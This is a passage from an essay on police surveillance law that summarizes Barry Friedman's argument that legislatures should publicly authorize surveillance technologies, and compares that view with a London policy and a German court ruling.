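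Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University, thinks both sides expect too much of courts. In *Unwarranted* (2017), he argues that the police should not use a surveillance method until a legislature or another accountable body has publicly authorized it. Judges get involved after the police have acted, and they mostly see searches that found something, because people rarely end up in court when a search of them finds nothing. Legislators can hear from those people, ask a vendor for test results and revise a rule when the technology changes.

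A majority may be willing to authorize surveillance of other people. Friedman answers that courts should still enforce the Constitution, and that searches without suspicion should apply to everyone or to people chosen at random. Voters who face the same cameras as their neighbors have a reason to care about the rules. This approach works well for cameras in a downtown shopping district but less well for a march, where a rule that applies to everyone can still mainly burden the people who attend.

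By Friedman's standard, the police should not have written the rules in the London policy themselves, although the court found those rules sufficient. The German court came closer to his view by requiring legislators to decide how serious a danger must be before the police may run the software.
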